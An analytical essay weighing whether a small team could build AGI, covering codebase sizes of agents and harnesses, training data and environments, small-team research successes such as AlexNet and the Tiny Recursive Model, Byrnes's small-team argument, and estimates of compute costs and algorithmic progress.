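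On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Mini-SWE-Agent's developers reported solving over 74 percent in spring 2026. OpenHands scored 77.6 percent, Claude Code 72.7 percent and Codex 69.1 percent. Developers measured these scores themselves using different models, so they aren't a valid ranking of the harnesses. Given these results, though, it is hard to argue that a coding agent needs hundreds of thousands of lines of code to solve such problems at all.

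Most of the extra code serves other purposes. About three-fifths of OpenCode's non-test code is for the terminal, web and desktop versions and for other programs that connect to it. Codex has over 100,000 lines for things like plugins, voice and communication between its parts. A company that sells an agent to millions of people needs much of this code, but a group trying to show that its agent can think could leave most of it out.

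Adding code to a very simple harness can improve results. The researchers describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a program automatically modified a harness that began with only a command line. The modified harness reached 71.9 percent on the same benchmark. Better tools, long-term memory and the code between the model and its tools produced the gains, while changes to the written instructions alone did not.

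Personal assistants show a similar range. OpenClaw connects a model to WhatsApp, Slack and many other services, and NanoClaw is a smaller alternative. NanoCo, the company that maintains NanoClaw, counts about 29,300 lines for it and 434,453 for OpenClaw, about 15 times as many. *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects* gives about 500 lines for NanoClaw and half a million for OpenClaw, a thousandfold difference. In February 2026, Karpathy put NanoClaw's core engine at about 4,000 lines, in a remark that Willison quotes. The three figures for NanoClaw probably cover different parts or versions of it, so the thousandfold comparison is unreliable.

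NanoClaw saves code by leaving out most of the connections. A user who wants Telegram asks a coding agent to add it, and the agent uses existing code if there is any or writes it if not. A disadvantage, according to the blog post, is that OpenClaw's developers can fix a security hole once for everybody, while each NanoClaw user may have a slightly different program with a slightly different hole.

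This weakens the comparison between AGI and Linux. Unlike the kernel, a system that can program doesn't have to start with every module it will eventually use, so its codebase could be much shorter at first than it is later. NanoClaw can do this only because it uses a powerful model, such as Claude, that someone else trained.

### Hand-made content in a new form

Nanochat's short program also relies on a lot of prepared data. The model first learns from about 24 gigabytes of web text, then trains on 568,000 conversations, exam questions and school maths problems, and then on another 21,400 examples. None of this adds to the line count, but without the data from the later stages the model would only continue documents instead of answering questions.

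Large developers now pay experts to write and grade such examples. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, one of the suppliers, had taken in over $1 billion in the previous year. Developers also buy reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulations in which a model practises a task and a program scores the result. An environment might imitate an online shop and check whether the model ordered the right item. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Cyc spent a fifth of $1 billion in 40 years.

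Hanson and Lenat have a better case than the length of microgpt suggests, because people are again writing down what experts know, on a scale that Cyc never reached. Cyc could only combine the rules it had, whereas a network that learns from examples can often do similar tasks that the examples don't cover, so they don't have to be complete or perfectly consistent.

Environments are closer to a traditional codebase, because each one is a program. If an AGI needed 10,000 of them at 5,000 lines each, that would be 50 million lines, more than the Linux kernel. Those numbers are illustrative, and the total depends mainly on how well skills carry over from one task to another. If practice at bookkeeping also makes a model better at planning a laboratory experiment, a developer can stop after a modest number of environments rather than building separate ones for every occupation.

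Even in the second case, each job would need someone who knows it to decide what counts as good work, though different people or agents could write the environments separately. A small group could copy the learning algorithm for free but be unable to afford this material, unless it can generate its own or use what others have published.

The table gives the line counts that are available for each layer, and who can get it free.

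| Layer and example | Lines | Source and date | Who can get it free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm: microgpt | 200 | Karpathy, February 2026 | Anyone |
| Small chatbot: nanochat | About 8,000 | Willison, October 2025 | Anyone |
| General library: PyTorch | 920,576 without Python; 1,190,840 with it | OpenNN and *pytorch / pytorch*, undated | Anyone |
| Dividing training among chips: veScale | About 77,000 | *veScale*, September 2025 | Anyone can use Megatron-LM, which does a similar job |
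| Chip libraries: NVIDIA's CUDA | No public total | – | Anyone, but they need NVIDIA's chips |
| Fault recovery and data pipelines | No public total | – | General tools are free; frontier developers keep most of their own private |
| Serving: vLLM | No count found | – | Anyone |
| Training environments | No public total | – | Some are public; developers buy or build others |
| Minimal coding agent: Mini-SWE-Agent | About 100 in the core, 5,000 in all | Barbaste and colleagues, July 2026 | Anyone |
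| Commercial coding agent: Codex | About 1.1 million | Barbaste and colleagues, July 2026 | Anyone, but the model costs money |
| Commercial coding agent: Claude Code | About 512,000 | *SDAD*, March 2026 | Nobody has a licence to reuse the leaked code |
| Personal assistants: NanoClaw and OpenClaw | About 29,300 and 434,453 | NanoCo, undated | Anyone, but most users pay for a model |

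## What small groups have achieved

Much of the code behind today's AI systems is free, so a small group now starts with far more than the 2009 commenter's teenager had. The group might use that code to find a key idea, to build a system that competes with the best, or to reach AGI before anyone else. These goals need very different amounts of labour and money, and success at one is weak evidence that a small group could achieve the others.

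### Finding a key idea

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a neural network, now known as AlexNet, to recognise objects in photographs. Training took five or six days on two gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each. In that year's ImageNet contest, the right label was missing from their system's top five guesses 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the best rival. Within a few years, most researchers in computer vision had switched to neural networks.

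Eight people, most of them at Google, described the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and translated English into German better than any earlier system.

Both groups made their advances with few resources, but only because they built on other people's work. AlexNet's basic design dated from the 1980s, and its training photographs came from ImageNet, which nearly 50,000 online workers had helped to label. The transformer extended a method that three researchers had published in 2014.

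Two famous successes don't tell us whether small teams are more original in general. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied this in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. For each paper, they counted the later papers that cite only that paper (*a*), those that cite both it and something in its reference list (*b*), and those that cite only its references (*c*). The disruption score is

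*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

If the counts are 60, 20 and 20, the score is 0.4. A paper that replaces its predecessors scores close to 1, and one that people nearly always cite alongside them scores close to −1.

As team size increased from one to 50, the disruptiveness of the work fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Papers by one person were about as likely as papers by five to be among the most cited, but 72 percent more likely to be among the most disruptive 5 percent. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so the cause isn't simply that original people prefer to work alone.

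Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli dispute the size of this effect in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024). Longer reference lists lower a paper's disruption score even if the paper is just as original. After adjusting for this and other factors, they found that the score fell only very slightly as teams grew, and began to rise at about eight authors. Most papers by small teams change nothing, so neither study shows that a particular small group is likely to succeed.

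### A tiny network that corrects its own answers

Small groups can also build systems that beat much larger ones at a narrow task. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), a single-author paper from Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with two layers and about 7 million weights.

The model's hardest tests were ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two collections of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI.

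A single wrong token can ruin a language model's answer. The Tiny Recursive Model instead produces a whole grid and then keeps revising it. It takes the question *x*, its current answer *y* and some working notes *z*, which are lists of numbers that need not make sense to a person. The same small network *f* first updates the notes six times and then the answer once:

*z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*)

*y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*)

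Three rounds of this make one improvement step, and the model takes up to 16 steps. Each round uses seven passes through the network, so the total is at most 7 × 3 × 16 = 336 passes, or 672 layers of calculation from two layers of weights. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every step and adjusts the weights, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it has.

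The model solved 44.6 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 percent of ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek R1, a language model with nearly 100,000 times as many weights, scored 15.8 and 1.3 percent. Another version learned from 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles and solved 87.4 percent of new ones, while several language models solved none. Adding two more layers made the Sudoku results worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a bigger network memorises such a small set of examples, but says she has no theory to back this up.

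Training for the ARC puzzles took about three days on four GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, the rate Karpathy suggests for nanochat, this would cost about $860, not counting failed experiments. The paper won first prize for papers in the 2025 contest, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

However, nobody has shown that the method leads to general intelligence. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku, mazes and the ARC puzzles, and the design that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes. Each network can give only one answer to a question, and none can hold a conversation.

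Even within ARC, the model depends on training for the specific puzzles. Each puzzle has an identifier, and the network learns a separate list of numbers for each identifier from that puzzle's worked examples. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, 2025) tested a public copy of the model with blank or random identifiers, and its score fell from 40 percent to zero. They suggest the identifier may retrieve a small program for that puzzle, which the rest of the network then runs. The model apparently has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can solve the puzzle, whereas a person can solve it from the examples straight away.

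They also found that the loop helped less than its design suggests. The model solved 38.25 percent of the puzzles after the first of four steps and 40.5 percent after the last. Voting helped more. The usual procedure runs the model on 1,000 copies of each puzzle with altered colours or rotations, and takes the most common answer. With a single attempt at each original puzzle, the model scored 29.25 percent.

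Other small groups have improved the idea. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) replaced the separate answer and notes with a single list of numbers, some of which change quickly and others slowly, and read the answer only from the slow ones. Their version scored 5.4 points higher on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 higher on ARC-AGI-2. They also list many other successors, including one that solves 99.9 percent of the Sudoku set, but most of this work is still about puzzles.

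### One person and other companies' models

Johan Land, an independent researcher, got a much higher score on ARC-AGI-2 by using the largest models he could rent. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system he developed over several months in 2025, with AI models helping him design and write it.

The system uses GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to generate up to 29 separate solutions to a puzzle. Eight attempts start from the puzzle as text, ten start from a picture of it, and eleven have the model write a program to transform the grids. GPT-5.2 then reads all the attempts, including their reasoning, and picks the two best answers. It does this three times, and a points system combines the choices into the two guesses the contest allows.

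A majority vote would often fail on the hardest puzzles because the models tend to make the same mistake. Land's judges could choose an answer that only one attempt had found, and this solved seven more test grids on the public puzzles than voting did.

In February 2026, ARC Prize announced an official score of 72.9 percent for Land's system, at $38.99 per puzzle. The best model without such a system, GPT-5.2 Pro, had scored 54.2 percent, and a system that the startup Poetiq built to direct Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54.0 percent. Land, working alone, briefly held the record with an official run of 120 puzzles that cost only about $4,700.

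Google's models overtook Land's score within weeks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 77 percent later that month for roughly $1 per puzzle, and Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that spends longer on each problem, reached about 85 percent. Land had expected something like this. He thinks stronger models would improve his method too, but its advantage over the best single model will probably shrink.

Land also depended on the companies that supplied his models, and would have had no system if they had refused to serve him. During his test on the public puzzles, 84 percent of his requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors. The Tiny Recursive Model doesn't depend on anyone's language model, but it solved only about a tenth as much of ARC-AGI-2 as Land's system did. Land's result is good evidence that one person can get more out of existing models, but much weaker evidence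 that one person could build such a model.

### Building a competitive model

A small group could once build a leading language model. OpenAI's 2018 paper on the first GPT had four authors, and training took a month on eight GPUs. The 2019 GPT-2 paper had six authors, the 2020 GPT-3 paper had 31, and the 2023 GPT-4 report credited about 280 people. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000.

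These lists aren't strictly comparable, because companies differ in whom they credit, but the lists have grown far too much for changes in crediting to explain all of it. Staff numbers are also hard to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people in 2026, but many of them sell products or run services.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual counterexample. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which by the company's own tests was about as good as the leading American chat models of the time. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" lists about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. That is far fewer than Google lists, but still many more than a few dozen.

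DeepSeek's report also contains the famous cost figure. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

The training run would have taken about 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 GPUs, or about 2.8 million GPU-hours. Keen's $20 million could have paid for three such runs.

However, the report says that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the work of developing R1, another DeepSeek model that was used to improve V3's reasoning. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. This outside estimate may be far off, but even a tenth of it would be nearly 30 times the published figure.

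So $5.6 million is roughly what the final run would cost a group that already knew exactly what to do. Such a group is more plausible now that DeepSeek has released the weights and described much of the method. A small group that uses them can start close to where DeepSeek finished, but by then it will probably be behind what the largest developers are building.

The number of authors grew from four to thousands while developers scaled up the same basic method. If someone discovered a very different method, a handful of people might again be enough to build the best system.

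### Byrnes's case for a small team

In 2025 Steven Byrnes argued that language models will never become superintelligent, by which he means able to figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks somebody will discover a simpler and more powerful learning method, and that a small team could then reach superintelligence almost without warning.

Byrnes argues mainly from his view that the human cortex runs a single learning algorithm. People invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the basic design of the brain. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but Byrnes points out that nobody has turned one into a program that can do what the cortex does. He concludes that at least one very powerful learning method is still undiscovered.

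Byrnes also expects the new method to remove most of the work of adapting an AI to each job. In his example, developers might prepare a language model to run a restaurant by collecting emails and files from successful restaurants, or by building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. Human restaurant owners do neither, and learn as they go. If an AI could learn the same way, nobody would need to buy or build thousands of training environments.

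His estimates are very low:

- Once the new method is clearly relevant to AGI, getting from there to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years.
- Training might need only one gaming GPU, though he expects researchers to use something like ten of the more powerful chips found in data centres.
- The discovery itself will probably come in 5 to 25 years, but he stresses that nobody knows.

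Thirty person-years is five people working for six years, but that count leaves out the work needed to make the method relevant, which Byrnes thinks is most of the work. He notes that people have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. A small team might finish the project, but it would be using what a much larger community had learned.

Byrnes responds to the objection that somebody would already have found such a method if it existed by giving examples of ideas that could have come earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He admits, however, that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare.

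The AI researcher Paul Christiano has made, in various forms, a more serious objection, which is that weaker versions usually come first. A partly working version of the new method would probably be useful for something. Companies would notice and invest in it, and a large industry would exist around the method by the time it reached AGI.

Byrnes replies that the early versions would look unimpressive. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing. A system that has to work things out for itself would get little attention until it could do something that language models can't. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person takes a lot of work, but little more is needed to take it far above human level.

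The dispute therefore depends on whether the method would be useful long before it was dangerous. AlexNet's history supports Christiano, because it was useful at once and Google bought its three creators' company within about six months. Large laboratories can also copy published advances quickly, as Carmack noted. Byrnes could answer that AlexNet was nowhere near AGI, so Google had plenty of time to react. If he is right that the last stage takes only weeks or months, large laboratories might still react too late.

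Several commenters doubted the biological part of his argument. One thought that the cortex does roughly what language models already do, and that the important difference lies in other parts of the brain. In that case, AGI might be a language model with a few additions, and the large developers would be best placed to build it. Another noted that several newer types of network have matched the transformer without clearly beating it, and took this as a sign that most progress comes from scale. Someone else replied that these networks could share a limitation that a very different method would avoid.

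Another objection was that a gaming GPU has too little memory. At one byte each, the brain's 100 trillion connections would take up 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a gaming GPU with 32 gigabytes. The commenter who raised this admitted that treating each connection as one weight is a very rough assumption. Byrnes's argument also doesn't depend on using a single GPU. Another commenter estimated that as much computing as a brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025, which many small groups could raise.

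Byrnes also has to explain why language models wouldn't find the new method first, which would give the advantage to the companies that own them. He expects the models to be no more than helpful research tools, like search engines and code libraries. Projects like the port of Bun make this harder to believe, although a model searching for an unknown learning method would have no old program to copy and no ready-made tests.

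The brain is good evidence that better learning methods exist, although it doesn't show that they are simple enough for a small team to find. The claim that a small team that found them would reach superintelligence before anyone could catch up has much less support, because it depends on Byrnes's estimate of how quickly the last stage would go, and nobody has seen that stage.

### Keen Technologies and Safe Superintelligence

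John Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, is testing whether a small staff can find the missing ideas. Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's New Holy Grail* reports that he founded it to work independently of what he calls the "groupthink" of scientists and large companies. Its first public milestone after its $20 million funding round was a partnership with Rich Sutton, chief scientific adviser of Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, according to Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023).

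In 2025, Carmack presented a robot that plays a real Atari console by watching the screen through a camera and moving a joystick (Amii, *Keen Technologies Research Directions*, 2025). He thinks too much research takes place in simulations that pause until the AI acts, whereas a real console keeps running. The robot may help with that problem, but it is a long way from the toddler-like AI that Carmack hoped for. He expected a breakthrough around 2030, so it is too early to call his effort a failure.

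Safe Superintelligence has a similar ambition and several hundred times as much money. Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three authors, co-founded it in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist. CTech reported that it had 10 employees when it raised its first $1 billion. The Decoder noted that its valuation then rose more than sixfold within months, although it had no product and had not said how it would make money.

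In July 2026, Nvidia invested another $5 billion in SSI and promised it access to the new Vera Rubin computing platform, according to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*. The funding rounds Xataka lists total $8 billion, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* gives a total of $7 billion and a staff of over 50. Xataka takes Nvidia's investment as a sign that the research is going well. That is possible, but Globes expects SSI to spend much of the money on Nvidia chips, which would make the investment less risky for Nvidia.

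By late August 2026, the company had still not released a model. One of its investors said the first would appear within about a week, and Globes reported speculation that the model could keep learning by changing its own weights as it read. Most current models can't do this, so it would be an important advance if true, but the claims came from unnamed experts and an anonymous test.

Safe Superintelligence has raised about $7 billion and has about 50 employees, according to Globes, which is about $140 million per employee. Even if each employee were paid $10 million a year, salaries would take 14 years to use up that money, so most of it is presumably for computing. The company is small, but its investors evidently don't expect it to reach superintelligence on cheap computers.

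## What computing the research needs

The largest expense in frontier AI is compute, and writing the code costs much less.

### Where the money goes

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, estimated OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024, when OpenAI rented nearly all its chips. Journalists had seen figures that OpenAI gave investors, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research. OpenAI's accounts spread the research costs over several years. Epoch assumed they were spread over two years, so it estimated that about $2 billion of research computing took place in 2024. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch combined them into $5 billion for research and development.

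Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The low ends give about $130 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the total for all of OpenAI's final runs at about $500 million, or 9.6 percent of its spending on research and development compute. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, artificial training data, tests of ideas before a final run, and models that OpenAI never released.

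The investor figures are approximate because they included projections for the last quarter of 2024. But Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that had to publish their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

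OpenAI's spending has risen a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* projects that the company would spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on all compute, roughly three times its total compute budget for 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

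Salaries are a large expense too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. But the COCOMO estimate for writing the Linux kernel, $1.47 billion, is less than a third of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. $5 billion would pay for 25 billion lines of code at the 20 cents a line that Carlini and Sumner spent on coding agents. Some of the coding is now a computing expense. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

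### Why finding an algorithm takes compute

Researchers have to test a learning algorithm by training a network with it, so most of the computing goes into trying many plausible ideas. The amount needed also depends on how large the test networks have to be, because some ideas hardly help a small network but help a large one a great deal.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out how common such ideas have been. An earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of published language models and concluded that better methods reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team looked for the individual improvements that would account for this reduction.

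The researchers took a small modern transformer, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that many language researchers used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage for the transformer, but the measured advantage at this size was 7.9-fold because the improvements partly overlapped.

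The researchers then trained both types of network at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million weights for the transformers. The transformer's advantage grew with size. At a harder error target, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute. This happens when the error of both networks falls as a power of compute, but at different rates. If the part of the error that training can remove is proportional to *C*⁻ᵇ for the old method and *C*⁻ᵈ for the new one, with *d* larger than *b*, then the compute saving grows as

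*saving* ∝ *C*^(1 − *b*/*d*)

where *C* is the compute that the old method uses. If *b* is three-quarters of *d*, for example, 10,000 times as much compute makes the saving ten times as large.

Extending the fitted curves to the large models of 2023 gives a 352-fold saving from replacing LSTMs with early transformers. A second change, which concerned how to divide compute between a bigger network and more data, gives a further 3.7-fold saving. Researchers at OpenAI had published a rule for this in 2020 that worked well at the sizes they tested but recommended too little data for much larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected it in 2022. Everything that helped equally at all sizes contributed only a factor of about 2.6, so the total is about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms:

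log 1,309 / log 3,360 ≈ 0.88

The two changes that depend on scale (together a factor of 1,309) therefore account for 88 percent of the gains.

These figures are uncertain. The large models of 2023 used about a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin, and a better-tuned LSTM might have kept up for longer. The researchers also didn't test improvements in training data or anything invented after 2023. However, the two changes still accounted for most of the gains when they varied the difference between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction.

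A group with few chips would have gained much less. At around 10¹⁶ operations, tiny by current standards, all the progress of the period may have been worth only a factor of 20, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. Such a group could also discard a good idea because it doesn't help on a small network. The transformer already had a clear advantage at small sizes, and its inventors needed only eight GPUs. But we can't tell from the successes how many ideas people tried on a small computer and gave up.

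Cunningham and colleagues show what an extreme version of this dependence would mean. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute, and suppose that

*capability* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. Beyond that point, even a much better algorithm would not help without more computing power. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation for Gundlach's result, that developers found algorithms suited to large computers because they were building ever larger ones. If so, good algorithms for small computers may exist that nobody has had much reason to look for.

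### Whether researchers can replace chips

Better researchers might need fewer experiments, because they choose better ones or learn more from small ones. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, people and compute can largely replace each other. If it is 0, research needs them in a fixed proportion, so extra people add nothing without extra compute.

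*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably good substitutes. The model based on this reasoning gave an estimate of 2.58.

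Their second model counts experiments close to the size of the best current models instead of raw compute. Such experiments became more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper, because the best models grew so fast. With this model, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

The difference matters enormously for a small group. Suppose that its researchers are as good and as numerous as a large laboratory's, but it has a hundredth of the compute. If people and compute have equal weight, the group's research output as a fraction of the laboratory's is

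*F* = (½ × 0.01ʳ + ½)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

The group achieves 35 percent of the laboratory's output if σ = 2.58, which makes *r* about 0.61, and 1 percent if σ is close to 0.

I don't think we can tell from the data which model is closer to the truth. There are only 27 observations, and the companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of their training compute. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, but estimating the second model requires measuring how that number varies. Epoch's later breakdown suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final training runs in 2024. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if it were constant, but they could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

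More recent work hasn't settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and suggest that a company could test it by giving its teams random amounts of labour and compute, though this would be expensive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI systems that take over research from people, but leaves out the compute for experiments and acknowledges that the need for this compute could hold up progress.

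AI systems that do research for a few dollars an hour would make labour abundant, so a small group might hope to do without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or compute. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up from models that had improved by 16 points since early 2025, which is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be increasing.

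### The falling cost of a known capability

New capabilities need ever more compute, but the amount needed to reproduce existing ones falls quickly. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5-fold a year. As a result, nanochat can train such a model overnight.

Estimates of the general rate vary widely. The study that Gundlach's team examined gives about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts models on a common scale of capability and gives about sixfold, with great uncertainty. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) says that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. The highest estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold, comes from *Catch-Up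 Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest, about 1.6-fold.

If a capability costs $100 million to train today, the cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000 to reach $100,000. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes log 1,000 / log *r* years.

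| Yearly fall in compute | Source | What the estimate describes | Years from $100 million to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | Training with the same data and model size | 14.7 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, across published models | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on many tests, on one scale | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | A high but possible rate for all improvements | 3.0 |
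| 16-fold | MIRI, low | The most economical models to reach a given score | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high | The same, averaged differently | 1.7 |

The estimates differ partly because some hold more things fixed. Gundlach's 1.6-fold estimate leaves out the compute that developers can save through better data and better choices of model size. The estimates also differ in which models they include. MIRI's analysis fits a line through only the models that set a new record for reaching some score with the least training compute. Developers of these models can copy published methods and train on the answers of stronger models, so this kind of progress should be faster than progress at the frontier. A high test score is also easier to reproduce with little compute than the general ability behind it.

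The 60-fold figure depends heavily on the method of averaging. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the analyst preferred the median, which is less affected by a few unusual models. At three of the score levels, the fitted lines correspond to progress of 17-fold to 26-fold a year. The analysis also omits many private models because only the companies know how much compute those models used. The analyst thought this omission would, if anything, make the estimate too low.

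The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the compute savings from the same series of modern models grow by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but don't grow at all when compared with ordinary transformers. A measured rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the compute that today's best method needs will fall at that rate.

Other studies that seem to confirm the threefold rate may be measuring something else. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post by Steven Byrnes, lists three well-known estimates that all imply that costs halve every six to eight months. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the price of running a model on a test, not the cost of training it. The study found that this price fell five- to tenfold a year, and it attributes about a threefold annual fall to algorithms. A smaller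 model trained for longer can be cheaper to run without being cheaper to train.

Even the fastest of these rates applies only to catching up, not to building the first AGI. The 1.7 years in the table begin only after somebody has spent the $100 million, and usually paid for the experiments too. If final training runs use a tenth of research and development compute, as at OpenAI, the pioneer pays about $1 billion for compute. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments and so to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this but Z.ai doesn't, so the saving from running fewer experiments is plausible but poorly measured.

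The leading models also advance while the small group catches up. Their training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If algorithms improve threefold a year for everyone, a group with fixed compute falls behind by another factor of four or five each year, even though its own models keep improving.

### Starting from open weights

A small group can avoid most of the cost of catching up by starting from released model weights, such as DeepSeek's. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU trailed the best models of any kind by a year or less on several tests of knowledge and reasoning and in users' ratings.

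If this lag applied to AGI, anyone with a gaming computer could run an AGI within about a year of the first one. But smaller models may be further behind on long or unfamiliar tasks than their scores indicate, and companies might not release the weights of such a powerful model. The lag also covers only running models at home, not training them.

### Hardware for a brain-like system

All of these costs are for systems like today's. Before ChatGPT appeared, Boaz Barak, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, estimated the cost of reaching AGI by making such systems larger. He thought it might take 10 to 100 trillion weights, compared with roughly 0.1 trillion in GPT-3, which he assumed had cost $5 million. A network 100 times as large also needs 100 times as much data, so it costs 10,000 times as much to train. Training would therefore cost $50 billion for 10 trillion weights and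 $5 trillion for 100 trillion. If Barak's guess about size was right, four years of threefold annual progress would reduce these costs to about $600 million and $60 billion.

A different design might need much less. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090 GPU could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He used "human-level" to mean able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His later small-team scenario relies on a similar view of the brain.

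Byrnes bases his estimate on the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second, so the brain handles at most about 10¹⁴ signals per second. If each signal takes one calculation, that is close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ calculations per second of an RTX 4090 graphics card. He thinks the true requirement is far lower, because engineers who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't need to simulate its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them.

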